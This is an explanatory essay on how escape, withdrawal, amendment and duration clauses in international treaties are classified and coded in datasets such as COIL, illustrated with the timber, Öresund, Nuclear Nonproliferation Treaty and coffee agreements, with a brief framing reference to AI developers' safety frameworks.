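# Coding escape, flexibility and withdrawal clauses in treaties, and in AI developers' safety frameworks

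## Why treaties contain clauses that loosen them

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Most treaties contain flexibility clauses, which allow a party to lawfully adjust, suspend, qualify or end its commitments. These clauses usually sit at the end of the text, among the "final clauses", and for a long time scholars passed over them as boilerplate. From about 2000, researchers began to record which clauses each treaty contains, across large numbers of treaties. They use the resulting datasets, such as Barbara Koremenos's Continent of International Law (COIL), to study why states write some treaties loosely and others tightly. The same question arises for AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which these companies state how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, because a developer can amend or waive its own framework without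 anyone else's consent.

The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, 2013) entered into force on 7 December 2011. Its members are countries that produce tropical timber and countries that buy it, and a council of all the members runs it. A country that joins must accept the whole text, because the agreement prohibits reservations, which are unilateral statements by which a joining state excludes or modifies some provisions for itself. A member in difficulty can use the escape clause, a provision that lets a party suspend some obligations for a time, under stated conditions, while remaining a party. Under this clause, as it stood in the United Nations negotiating text, the Council may by special vote relieve a member of an obligation because of "exceptional circumstances or emergency or force majeure", if the member's explanation satisfies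 the Council.

To change the wording for everyone, members use the amendment procedure. The Council recommends a change, which takes effect once large majorities of both the producing and the consuming members have accepted it. The agreement lapses after ten years unless the Council extends or renegotiates it. A clause that brings the parties back to bargain over the terms in this way is a renegotiation provision. A member can also leave by giving written notice under the withdrawal clause (other treaties speak of exit or denunciation). The withdrawal takes effect after a notice period of ninety days. Some treaties also bar withdrawal during a waiting period after entry into force, but this one does not. Withdrawal needs nobody's permission, which is slightly odd given that a member needs the Council's vote to suspend a single duty.

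### The kinds of clause

The international lawyer Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, sorts flexibility devices by when in a treaty's life they apply, whether one state can use them alone or the parties must act together, and whether they are written into the text (formal) or develop in practice (informal). A shortened version of his scheme follows.

| Stage | Formal, one state alone | Formal, parties together | Informal |
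|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Reservations, declarations, limits on the territory covered | Phased obligations, provisional application, a minimum number of ratifications | Statements of future intent, reliance on unratified treaties |
| Treaty in force | Escape clauses, exclusions that the state itself judges | Amendment, general exceptions, lighter duties for developing countries, delegation to a court | A state's own reading of vague terms, withheld funding, unwritten side agreements, non-compliance |
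| End of obligations | Withdrawal | Limited duration, suspension, termination | Non-participation, disuse |

The difference between escape and withdrawal matters most for what follows. A state that uses an escape clause suspends some or all of its obligations but remains a party to the treaty. The suspension is normally temporary and a response to unusual circumstances. In human rights treaties it is called derogation, and it covers certain rights obligations during a public emergency. A state that withdraws ends both its obligations and its membership. A treaty with many parties generally continues among the rest, but a treaty between two states ends when either leaves.

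Non-compliance is a strange entry in the table, since breaking a treaty is not a lawful way of loosening it. Helfer includes it because some scholars regard occasional violation as a safety valve for the system. Researchers who code only the text of treaties will miss everything in the informal column. A treaty with no flexibility clauses may still bind its parties quite loosely if they interpret vague terms to suit themselves or stop attending meetings.

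In *IL/IR Symposium*, a comment on Helfer's chapter, the lawyer Edward Swaine objects that "escape" implies leaving for good, and he would prefer a word like "avoidance" for temporary relief. He also doubts the line between unilateral and collective devices, because states often cannot use the unilateral ones alone, and particular states can capture the collective ones. The timber agreement supports his doubt, because a member asks for relief for its own reasons and benefit, but the Council grants it. The clause is therefore partly unilateral and partly collective. The scheme is still useful if we use it to ask who starts the process and whose agreement is needed, and accept that the answers may be mixed.

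States also use some of these devices in place of others. Helfer cites the lawyer Richard Bilder, who argued in 1981 that an agreement that is short-lived or easy to leave has less need for more specific protections. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, allows no reservations to any of its nearly 200 conventions, because they would be at odds with a system in which workers and employers negotiate alongside governments. But some conventions set standards for designated countries only, some let a state ratify in parts, and others let it exclude certain industries or types of worker. These options let a government tailor its duties much as a reservation would, so anyone who looked only for reservations would think these treaties far more rigid than they are.

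### What a state gains and risks

Flexibility clauses can persuade states to join treaties they would otherwise stay out of. Suppose a state gains 2 from a promise in an ordinary year and loses 30 in a crisis year, and one year in ten brings a crisis. On average the promise is worth $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 30 = -1.2$ a year, so the state stays out. If an escape clause lets it suspend the promise in crisis years without loss, the average becomes $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and it joins. The clause works as insurance, a comparison Helfer also makes. Because it removes the worst outcomes, more states ratify, and those that do can accept deeper promises, meaning ones that require larger changes in what they were already doing. The clause may even improve compliance, since a government under sudden pressure can lawfully suspend duties it would otherwise have broken.

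If the state invokes the clause only in real crises, the other parties lose the benefit of its promise one year in ten. If it can pass off ordinary inconvenience as a crisis and suspends its promise every other year, they lose half of what they bargained for. A government that expects its partners to suspend their promises often has less reason to spend money on carrying out its own, so a loose clause can weaken cooperation before anyone has used it. Easy withdrawal has a similar effect, and it also lets a state extract concessions merely by threatening to leave.

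A clause that makes release very hard brings back the problems it was meant to solve. Fewer states join or they promise less, and some parties violate the treaty outright when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Negotiators therefore look for conditions that a state in real difficulty can meet but that would deter an opportunist. These include a defined kind of emergency, a time limit, a duty to explain, a notice period or, in some trade treaties, compensation. Such conditions may not exist for every subject, because they depend on outsiders being able to tell difficulty from convenience, which is often impossible.

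Swaine points out that this dilemma assumes negotiators who weigh the interests of all the parties, whereas a particular government may mainly consider whether it or its partners will need relief. The more a state expects to face complaints rather than bring them, the wider it wants the clauses to be. Swaine concedes that this is hard to prove and harder to model.

### Rational Design

*The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a 2001 paper by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, is the most influential attempt to turn this reasoning into testable claims. It assumes that states design institutions to advance their own interests, and that differences between institutions are therefore not random. It defines an institution as any explicit arrangement that states negotiate to require, forbid or permit behaviour, which covers an ordinary treaty as well as the World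 Trade Organization. The paper tries to explain five features of institutions: flexibility, membership, the scope of issues, the centralisation of tasks and the control of decisions.

What does the explaining is the cooperation problem, the obstacle that an agreement has to overcome. One such obstacle is enforcement, the strength of each party's incentive to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues measure it by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation survives. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight a state gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's, between 0 and 1. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 a year, while cheating pays 5 once and then 1 a year after the other side retaliates. Cooperation is the better choice if

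$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. Raise the one-off gain from cheating to 9 and the threshold climbs to three quarters, so only more patient states will keep the bargain. An agreement on technical standards, where nobody gains by deviating, has no enforcement problem in this sense.

A distribution problem arises when several agreements would leave everyone better off but the parties disagree about which to choose. When Canada and the United States divide the salmon catch off the Pacific coast, they may know how many fish there are and still disagree about the shares. The number of parties is a separate obstacle, and in the framework this category also includes inequalities of power among them.

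Uncertainty comes in three forms. States may not know what others are doing (whether a neighbour is cutting its sulphur emissions), what others want (whether a rival is arming for defence or for conquest), or what the consequences of an agreement will be. Koremenos and colleagues call the third form "uncertainty about the state of the world". Their example is the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Several states claim the islands, and nobody knows how much oil lies there or what it will be worth.

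The framework then distinguishes two depths of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a party deal with a shock while the terms stay as they are. For example, an escape clause in a trade treaty lets a government protect its steelmakers for a while when steel imports surge, while the rest of the treaty stays in force. Transformative flexibility lets the parties change the terms themselves, through a renegotiation provision or an end date that forces them to bargain again. Commodity agreements have typically had initial terms of five to seven years for this purpose. States can also change an agreement's duration later. In September 2022 the council of the International Cocoa Agreement adopted amendments that gave the agreement an indefinite duration with a review every five years, according to the trade publication Comunicaffe. The United Nations' *Amendments to the International Cocoa Agreement,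 2010* (2022) sets out the procedure the council used, in which it recommends a change to the parties.

Three conjectures link flexibility to the cooperation problems. They are called conjectures because they were not derived formally from a single model. Each describes the effect of changing one condition while everything else stays the same.

Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. States in this framework dislike risk, so they are reluctant to accept a bargain that might turn out badly unless they can adjust it. They may also want to learn how a treaty works before they settle its terms. For the first thirty years of the Antarctic Treaty, the parties could change it only by unanimous consent. After that, when they knew much better who gained from the treaty, any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. But the parties learn little by waiting,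 and a planned renegotiation is worth less, when outside events make it hard to isolate the agreement's own effect.

Flexibility also increases with the severity of the distribution problem. This reasoning builds on the political scientist James Fearon's observation that a long-lasting agreement discourages cheating, because there is more future cooperation to lose, but makes the original bargaining fiercer, because a bad share lasts longer. A series of shorter agreements can ease the bargaining because nobody has to accept a poor division permanently, and under certain conditions the prospect of the next agreement still deters cheating on the present one.

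The 2001 article conjectures that flexibility decreases as the number of parties grows, although Helfer's summary has it increasing. Renegotiation among forty states is slow, and each can hold up the deal for a larger share. Unilateral escape also becomes harder to manage, because each party is tempted to stretch the clause. Koremenos and colleagues observe that commodity agreements with about forty members come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7, the group of seven large industrial economies. But they expect the number of parties to make little difference to withdrawal clauses, and they suggest that large groups may replace renegotiation with escape clauses under central monitoring. The conjecture is therefore partly about the kind of flexibility that states choose, and a single flexibility score for each treaty could miss the effect.

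This scheme has no conjecture that ties flexibility to enforcement. In it, states deal with cheating by other means, such as central monitoring or linking one issue to another.

The first evidence came from eight studies in the same journal issue, on subjects from aviation to prisoners of war. In their concluding article, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, count five studies for the conjecture on uncertainty, three for and one against the conjecture on distribution, and one for the conjecture on number. This is encouraging for uncertainty but close to no evidence for number. The editors had asked contributors to take up whichever conjectures were relevant to their cases, and they acknowledge that this may leave unrecorded the cases where the problem exists but the clause does not. Two of the contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, also pointed out that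 rigidity has benefits which the conjectures leave out. If one state pays another to stop polluting a shared river, each wants the other held to the exact terms. Later critics have questioned the premise of rational design itself, but the logic and the early cases both give fairly good support to the small claim that states facing an uncertain future leave themselves room to adjust.

### When the text is silent

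When negotiators leave something out of a treaty, by oversight or because they could not agree, the law of treaties supplies a default rule. The main defaults are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, and they differ sharply from one kind of clause to another.

States can make reservations by default. Article 19 allows a state to make one when signing or joining a treaty unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that don't include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If the treaty doesn't mention reservations, only the last limit applies. Without its ban on reservations, the timber agreement would have let a country try to join while excluding, say, a reporting duty, and the dispute would have been over whether the agreement could still serve its purpose.

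Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, amending a treaty requires the parties' agreement. For multilateral treaties, Article 40 requires that every party be notified of a proposal to amend the treaty for all of them, and lets each take part in the decision and the negotiation. A state that does not accept the new text is not bound by it, so the old and new versions can both be in force. States also have no general right to suspend their obligations. Under Article 57, the parties may suspend a treaty if its provisions allow it or if they all consent.

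The lack of a clause restricts parties most when they want to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* recounts that the exceptions are vague because the drafters could not agree on anything more precise. In a 1957 report to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the text, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that treaties silent on withdrawal should last until all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, preferred to list treaties by type. States could leave trade treaties, alliances and the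 founding treaties of international organisations, but not boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. The drafters disagreed over the lists and compromised on the wording about intention and nature.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded that no party could withdraw. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because related treaties from the same period did provide for withdrawal, and that the rights belonged to the people of the country, whatever its government later decided. The United Nations Secretary-General relied on Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which permits withdrawal when all the other parties consent, and also concluded that North Korea could not leave on its own.

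Other states have left treaties that lack a withdrawal clause, with mixed success. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and several Eastern European states left its agencies in the 1950s, but they soon returned, accepted that they had only stopped participating for a time, and paid part of their missed dues. A treaty with no withdrawal clause may therefore be one that no party can lawfully leave or one that any party can leave on a year's notice, and recording only that the clause is missing does not show which.

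## How a treaty text is turned into flexibility data

On 5 April 1974, Denmark and Sweden signed an agreement to protect the Öresund, the strait between them, from pollution. The preamble, printed in the Government of Sweden's *Överenskommelse med Danmark om skyddandet Öresund mot föroreningar* (1975), gives the strait's importance for fishing and recreation as the reason, and adds that two wider environmental conventions from earlier that year did not protect it well enough. Barbara Koremenos drew this treaty at random for the COIL dataset, so we can follow it from the register to the spreadsheet.

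### Drawing the sample

COIL takes its agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, member states must register every treaty they make, and they cannot rely on an unregistered one before any UN body. The series is therefore the most complete list of treaties. It held more than 50,000 agreements when *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) described the sampling method. Koremenos picked subject headings in four areas: economics (monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities), the environment, human rights, and security. For each area, she printed the list of agreements, shuffled it with a random number generator, and checked each agreement against five exclusion rules.

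She rejected agreements that only arrange other negotiations, have fewer than two states as parties, are too vague for anyone to observe whether a party had performed, merely carry out another agreement, or extend an agreement already on the list. Most of the rejected agreements were between one state and an international organisation. The Öresund agreement refers to two other conventions but stays in because it adds duties to theirs.

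A renegotiated agreement counts as a new one, which affects any figure for duration. Suppose ten pairs of states each cooperate for forty years under one permanent treaty, while ten other pairs cooperate for the same period under ten-year treaties, renegotiating each time. The register then holds 10 permanent agreements and 40 finite ones, so 80 percent of the agreements are finite, although only half of the pairs use finite treaties. In a real case, the United States and Taiwan made four separate food-aid agreements in the 1950s and 1960s (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Koremenos argues that we should care about how long the cooperation lasts, not how long any single agreement does.

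Percentages for "international agreements" in general also depend partly on how many agreements of each type are in the sample. In the 2009 version, 71 of the 145 agreements were economic. The project judged that 80% of those faced uncertainty about the state of the world, against 48% of the environmental ones. The figure for the whole sample was 66%, but it would fall to about 60% if the four subject areas counted equally.

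The later dataset has 234 agreements, dated 1925 to 2004, a small number compared with the register. Koremenos defends the size as a trade-off. She chose to ask many questions about each agreement and pay for repeated coding, and she argues that each further agreement would have added less precision than the one before. The sample omits informal deals.

### Filling in the questionnaire

Coders answer more than 500 questions about each agreement, in ten sections. The last section covers flexibility, with questions on duration, extension, review, renegotiation, amendment, escape, withdrawal, termination, reservations and declarations. Coders use only the text of the agreement because, Koremenos argues, disputes over what the negotiators "really meant" would never end, and for most agreements in a random sample nobody could find out.

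The coders are students who train for nine months, including two semester-long courses with Koremenos. The questionnaire gives them access to a glossary that defines the key terms and gives examples from well-known treaties. Many of them code for two years, and the glossary helps them keep interpreting the terms the same way. Koremenos offers the glossary, the questionnaire and a selection of the coders' written justifications to the public in *Data Files*.

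At least two people code each agreement independently. In the 2009 account, they disagreed on about 15 questions per agreement, or 4% of the quantitative ones, with a range from 2% to 15%. Koremenos then settled each disagreement in consultation with the coders. The coders worked through one agreement at a time, which helps them understand an ambiguous clause in context but makes it harder to apply a category consistently across the sample. For some variables, a third coder therefore went through all the agreements looking only at that variable. Koremenos used this check for precision, meaning how exactly a treaty states what the parties must do, because coding it takes more judgement than most questions.

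Four percent is a low rate of disagreement, but it is an average over hundreds of questions, many of them easy. It could hide a much higher rate on a few hard ones. Consider whether an agreement has an escape clause, which is true of 19% of the sample according to Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. Two coders who each ticked "yes" at random for 19% of the agreements would still agree most of the time:

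$$0.19^2 + 0.81^2 \approx 0.69.$$

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agreed on escape clauses in 96% of cases, kappa would be 0.87, which is good. If they agreed in 85% of cases, it would be only 0.51. An overall rate of 4% is compatible with either.

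The same arithmetic applies when a language model replaces the student coders. A program that always answered "no escape clause" would match COIL on 81% of agreements, so overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging how well a model codes flexibility. The useful figures are, for each type of clause, the share of human-coded clauses that the model finds and the share of its finds that the human coders confirm. Researchers would also have to tell the model how to handle annexes and missing clauses, and those decisions can change a result more than coding errors do.

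### Coding the problem behind the treaty

To test whether states choose flexibility because of the problems they face, researchers also need data on those problems. In COIL, Koremenos and a separate group of students code them. They look at an agreement's substantive goals, read about relations between the parties and the state of the subject at the time, and record every cooperation problem they find. If the same person coded both the treaty's provisions and the problems, they might be readier to conclude that the future was uncertain after noting a five-year term, which would bias the test in the theory's favor.

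For the Öresund agreement, the coders found four problems. Neither government could see with the naked eye what the other side was discharging. Nobody knew how much pollution the strait already held or how much it could take. Towns and factories on both sides would save money by cheating. Finally, each country's waste water damaged the other's fishing and recreation. The coders judged this negative externality (a cost that one party's activity imposes on another) the most important of the four.

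The Öresund coders based their judgment of uncertainty about the state of the world on more than the treaty's goals. They also cited the joint Danish-Swedish commission, which was left to define the areas where water renews itself poorly, and the scientific studies that would lead to further rules. But a commission with power to fill in the rules is itself a design feature, and arguably a flexible one. The two groups of coders are therefore less separate than they sound, because both read the same treaty and some of its design is evidence about the problem. This overlap is a smaller problem for a test on end dates, which those coders did not mention, than for a test on delegation.

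Hindsight is another risk. For a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius, the coders recorded uncertainty partly because the economist James Meade had predicted disaster for Mauritius in 1961, but the articles they cite for this were published in 2001. Koremenos concedes that coding the problems is much less straightforward than coding the clauses and always involves an inference, but she sees no other way to study a random sample covering so many subjects. I think she is right, but the data on problems therefore deserve less confidence than the data on clauses.

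The 2016 version of the data replaced yes or no with "high" and "low", where low can mean that a problem exists but is mild. *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to Koremenos's book on the project, defines an enforcement problem as high if at least some of the states would do better by cheating while others cooperate than they would if everyone cooperated. Arms control usually meets this test because no state wants to limit a weapon while its partner secretly builds more, but women's rights do not, since a state has no reason to stop letting women vote just because its partner does. To code uncertainty about the state of the world as high, coders had to argue that shocks could substantially change who gains from the agreement, or that nobody could tell how it would work in practice.

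### Where code sheets differ

Other teams cover more agreements in less detail. The IEA Database Project, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell directs at the University of Oregon, collects international environmental agreements and splits their texts into short labelled passages. For example, one record holds only the signature line of a Nordic treaty, its label and the surnames of two coders, so it is easy to check which words a code is based on. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists what various teams have recorded about environmental agreements, in sets of 29 to 2,720 agreements. The entries on flexibility include duration and reservations for 517 agreements, by Mitchell and colleagues (2020), and amendment procedures for 847, by Bélanger and Morin (2023). For trade, which has no separate heading in COIL, the usual source is the Design of Trade Agreements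 (DESTA) database. It covers preferential trade agreements since the 1940s and records both what they liberalise and the safeguards that let a government suspend its concessions.

These projects differ in how much they record about each clause. The simplest method is to mark it present or absent. Coded this way, 19% of COIL's agreements have escape clauses and 70% have withdrawal clauses, and only 13 agreements have no escape clause, withdrawal clause or limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the introduction to Koremenos's book, reports that 96% of the agreements have some kind of flexibility. A feature that nearly every treaty has can't explain much about how treaties differ, so most of the interesting variation is in the details. COIL's coders therefore also record whether a state needs approval to use an escape clause, whether it must prove extenuating circumstances, how much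 notice it must give before withdrawing, and how long it must wait before it may withdraw.

The timber agreement described earlier and a 1971 Nordic agreement on oil pollution at sea both have a withdrawal clause, so they score the same if coders record only whether a clause exists. But a member can leave the timber agreement in ninety days, while withdrawal from the Nordic agreement takes effect twelve months after the Danish government receives the notice, or later if the notice names a later date (IEA Database Project, *Agreement Concerning Cooperation in Taking Measures Against Pollution of the Sea*, 1971). Cut-off points can also exaggerate small differences. One flexibility index on the Laval list gives a point for a notice period of less than twelve months. The timber agreement earns the point, but the Nordic agreement narrowly misses it and is scored the same as a treaty with a five-year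 notice period would be.

A treaty's text also doesn't show what states did later. The Nordic oil agreement replaced one from December 1967, which ended on 16 October 1971, the day the new one entered into force, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden concerning co-operation to ensure compliance* (1972). Someone coding only the 1967 text could not know that the treaty lasted less than four years, or that it ended because the same four states agreed on a new one.

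Data on how agreements are used can also mislead, because a researcher who hasn't read the text would count a planned expiry as a failure. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long US treaties and executive agreements stayed on the government's annual list of treaties in force. He found that treaties lasted longer and concluded that they signal a more serious commitment. Koremenos objected that many executive agreements drop off the list because they were meant to end. In her data on 76 agreements with US participation, executive agreements are far more likely than treaties to have a finite term.

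Koremenos's data on reservations record what states did. She reports that 32% of human rights agreements and 1% of economic ones had reservations attached at entry into force. Mitchell and colleagues instead recorded whether the treaty text allows reservations at all. The two kinds of data are easy to mix up because both could appear under "reservations" in a table, but they are not comparable.

Coders must also decide which documents count as the treaty. Four years after the Öresund agreement was signed, the two governments exchanged notes that reworded part of Article 3. The proposal, in the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Ministeriella noter med Danmark om ändring i överenskommelsen den 5 april 1974* (1978), refers to a letter from the commission that the agreement had set up. Coding only the 1974 text would miss the amendment, which is good evidence of how flexible the arrangement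 was. Annexes raise a similar difficulty, because states often put technical detail there so that they can update it more easily than the main text. Bélanger and Morin cover amendment procedures for both the main text and annexes. A dataset with a single answer per treaty would have to choose one procedure or combine the two.

Missing clauses cause the most trouble in coding. Of the 517 agreements that Mitchell and colleagues coded, 368 have no wording on reservations, 81 ban them, and 68 allow at least some. The share of agreements that permit reservations is 13% if we count a missing clause as a ban, and 84% if we count it as permission, which is the Vienna Convention's default. We can't count every missing clause as permission, because the default for withdrawal is the opposite. It is safest to code missing clauses as a separate category, as Mitchell and colleagues do, and let users of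 the data decide how to interpret them for each type of clause.

Negotiators may also leave an important provision out deliberately. Koremenos (2014) argues that they sometimes do this with punishment provisions and rely on informal punishment instead. This is her explanation for why the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements that began in the 1960s have very detailed ones. If this is true of punishment, it could also be true of flexibility. A dataset built from treaty texts would then correctly show that a provision is absent but mislead readers about how the treaty works.

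### Two figures for duration

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that just over half of environmental agreements and over 80% of economic ones have a finite duration. The coding by Mitchell and colleagues, as Université Laval lists it, gives a very different impression.

| Wording on duration | Agreements | Share of all 517 | Share of the 155 with any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
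| None | 362 | 70.0% | – |
| Indefinite | 72 | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Self-extending | 55 | 10.6% | 35.5% |
| Limited | 28 | 5.4% | 18.1% |

Only about 5% of the agreements in the Mitchell data have a plainly limited term. Part of the gap with COIL may come from self-extending agreements, which run for a set period and then continue unless someone acts to stop them. COIL's sampling rules describe such agreements as having "a specified duration", which suggests that its coders would call them finite. Counting them as finite raises the share in the Mitchell data to 16%.

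If we also drop the agreements with no wording on duration, the finite share rises to 54%, almost exactly the COIL figure. The match is probably a coincidence. Koremenos gives her figure as a share of environmental agreements in general, not of those that mention duration. She also describes end dates as departures from a default of indefinite duration, which implies that a silent agreement counts as indefinite. If so, both datasets include silent agreements in the denominator, and the treatment of silence explains none of the gap between their finite shares. It does have a large effect on the indefinite share, which in the Mitchell data is 14% if we count only explicit wording and 84% if we include the silent agreements.

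The choice of agreements is the most likely explanation for the remaining difference of about 36 percentage points. According to *The COIL sample* (2016), COIL includes both bilateral and multilateral agreements. Small bilateral deals often cover a single project or a few years of funding, and many studies of environmental treaties leave them out. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), for example, covers only agreements with three or more parties. The Laval list doesn't show how many of the 517 agreements are bilateral, but 136 are open to new members, which would be unusual for a bilateral treaty.

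We can work out how different bilateral agreements would need to be. Suppose that 52% of COIL's environmental agreements are finite, that half of them are bilateral, and that the multilateral half resembles the Mitchell data, with 16% finite. The finite share $x$ among the bilateral agreements must then satisfy

$$0.5x + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.52,$$

which gives $x = 0.88$. If 70% of the agreements are bilateral, $x$ falls to 0.67. Both values are believable, given that over 80% of COIL's economic agreements are finite. There is also some indirect support in the American data, where executive agreements are both more often bilateral and more often finite than treaties.

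Chance is a weaker explanation. The 2009 sample had only 25 environmental agreements, so the 52% share has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. But even the low end, 32%, is twice the highest comparable figure from the Mitchell data. The choice of agreements therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, and self-extending terms for up to 11 points of it. Koremenos's public files list the agreements and name the parties to each bilateral one, so readers can check this by splitting her environmental sample in two and counting the end dates in each half.

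## End dates, renegotiation and amendment

The parties to a treaty can provide for changing its terms for everyone in three main ways. They can set an end date, after which cooperation under the treaty stops unless they reach a new agreement. They can schedule a review or renegotiation, during which the treaty stays in force. Or they can include an amendment procedure that a party can start when it wants a change. All three provide the transformative flexibility described earlier.

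| Way of changing the terms | Who starts it | Who must agree | What binds a party that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Nobody, because the date arrives anyway | Every state that is to join the next agreement | Nothing, once the old agreement has lapsed |
| Scheduled review or renegotiation | The calendar, or a party once a set date has passed | Usually all parties, unless the treaty sets a majority | The existing terms |
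| Amendment procedure | A party or the treaty's council | All parties or a majority, depending on the clause | The old text, the new text or nothing, depending on the clause |

The last column matters a good deal in bargaining. When an agreement is about to lapse, a state that badly needs it may have to accept worse terms. At a scheduled review, the existing terms continue if the talks fail, so a state that likes those terms can refuse any change. The same governments could therefore reach quite different bargains on the same subject, depending on whether they are negotiating over an expiring agreement or at a scheduled review.

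Many treaties combine these devices. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, provided for periodic review conferences and an initial term of 25 years. The parties then had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

### Signing before anyone knows who gains

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) formally models why states might begin with a limited term. In the model, two states expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. She treats the agreement as an experience good, something whose value people discover only by using it. If the states sign permanently, one of them may get a poor share and be tempted to break the agreement. If they sign for a limited term, they can see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate the division.

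The simplest version of the model has two periods. The states settle on an expected division that reflects their bargaining power. They then choose between no agreement, one agreement covering both periods, and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Both states dislike risk, and they start with the same beliefs and revise them as results come in. They can't feasibly write a contract that covers every contingency, and the model deducts from a state's payoff for renegotiating or reneging. A longer version has no final period. In that version, the states choose between a permanent agreement and a finite one followed by a permanent one, and decide when to renegotiate.

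It is hard to separate the agreement's effects from other influences. A fish stock may recover because of a new quota or because the water was warmer that year. Koremenos calls these other influences noise. As in the Rational Design conjecture, uncertainty about the agreement makes renegotiation more valuable, and noise makes it less valuable.

A simplified example, which is not Koremenos's own, shows both effects. Suppose two states plan to cooperate for 20 years and care equally about each year. The risk of a bad division costs each of them the equivalent of $u$ a year, and they need $n$ years of observation to halve their uncertainty. They can renegotiate once, after $T$ years, using their best estimate at that point. Leaving aside the expense of renegotiating, each state's total cost is

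$$uT + (20-T)\,\frac{un}{n+T}.$$

The first part is the loss from keeping the original division, and the second is the loss from what the states still don't know after they renegotiate. A permanent agreement with no renegotiation has a loss of $20u$.

| Situation | $u$ | $n$ | Best first term | Cost if permanent | Cost with renegotiation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | 4 years | 200 | 72 | 128 |
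| More noise | 10 | 9 | 7 years | 200 | 143 | 57 |
| Half the initial uncertainty | 5 | 2 | 5 years | 100 | 46 | 54 |

If renegotiating costs each state 60, it is worth doing only in the baseline. The states learn too slowly when there is more noise, and when there is less initial uncertainty they have less to correct, which the same noise hides more easily (this is why $n$ rises to 2). Even in the baseline, the states can renegotiate too early. If they did so after one year, their cost would be 105, because they would be fixing the division for 19 years based on one year's results.

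Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Its parties were unsure how it would affect their security, their economies and their access to nuclear technology. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the treaty, adds that the United States' European allies, who had worries of this kind, expressly demanded the 25-year limit. Some of these fears faded with experience, including that the treaty would block European integration. The model predicts this pattern of a finite agreement followed by a permanent one, although a single case can't rule out other reasons for the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent.

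The coffee agreements fit this model less well. In negotiating the 1962 agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Koremenos argues that the fight would have been intractable without a limited term. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. But the African producers were mainly waiting to become stronger, rather than to learn how the agreement worked, and the 2001 model holds bargaining power constant. When a term ends, states that have learned what they needed to know can sign permanently, but states that expect further shifts in the market will want another end date.

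### End dates across many agreements

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tests a broader version of the argument on a random sample of agreements from the four subject areas that COIL covers. It holds that events beyond states' control may change what they gain from an agreement after they sign it, and that an end date insures them against this. It predicts more end dates where uncertainty is greater and where states are more averse to risk, and fewer where end dates have greater drawbacks. Koremenos reports that the data strongly supported these predictions.

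Coders judged the level of uncertainty, as in the COIL procedure described earlier. Quota agreements for coffee or sugar, for example, count as highly uncertain. In the later COIL sample, 60% of all agreements also count as highly uncertain, and Koremenos reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration.

Comparing economic and environmental agreements gives a very rough idea of how much this uncertainty could affect the use of end dates. Economic agreements have end dates more often (over 80%, against just over half), and the 2009 data recorded this uncertainty in them more often by a similar margin (80% against 48%). For uncertainty alone to explain the whole gap in end dates, almost every uncertain agreement would need to have one, and only about a tenth of the others. That is hard to believe, so economic agreements probably have end dates for other reasons too. The simplest is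 that many of them cover a task that finishes. A loan agreement serves little purpose once the borrower has repaid the loan, however predictable the repayments were.

The parties' history may also matter. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that rational design theories overlook prospective partners' existing agreements with each other. Two governments that have worked together under several earlier treaties may not need a trial period, even in an uncertain field. A test that compares agreements only by subject matter would not detect this.

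### Do short terms show weak commitment?

The conventional view in international relations is that states make their promises credible by limiting their own freedom to back out. On this view, a government that signs an agreement for five years looks less serious than one that signs with no end date. Nyarko's comparison of treaties with executive agreements rests on a similar idea.

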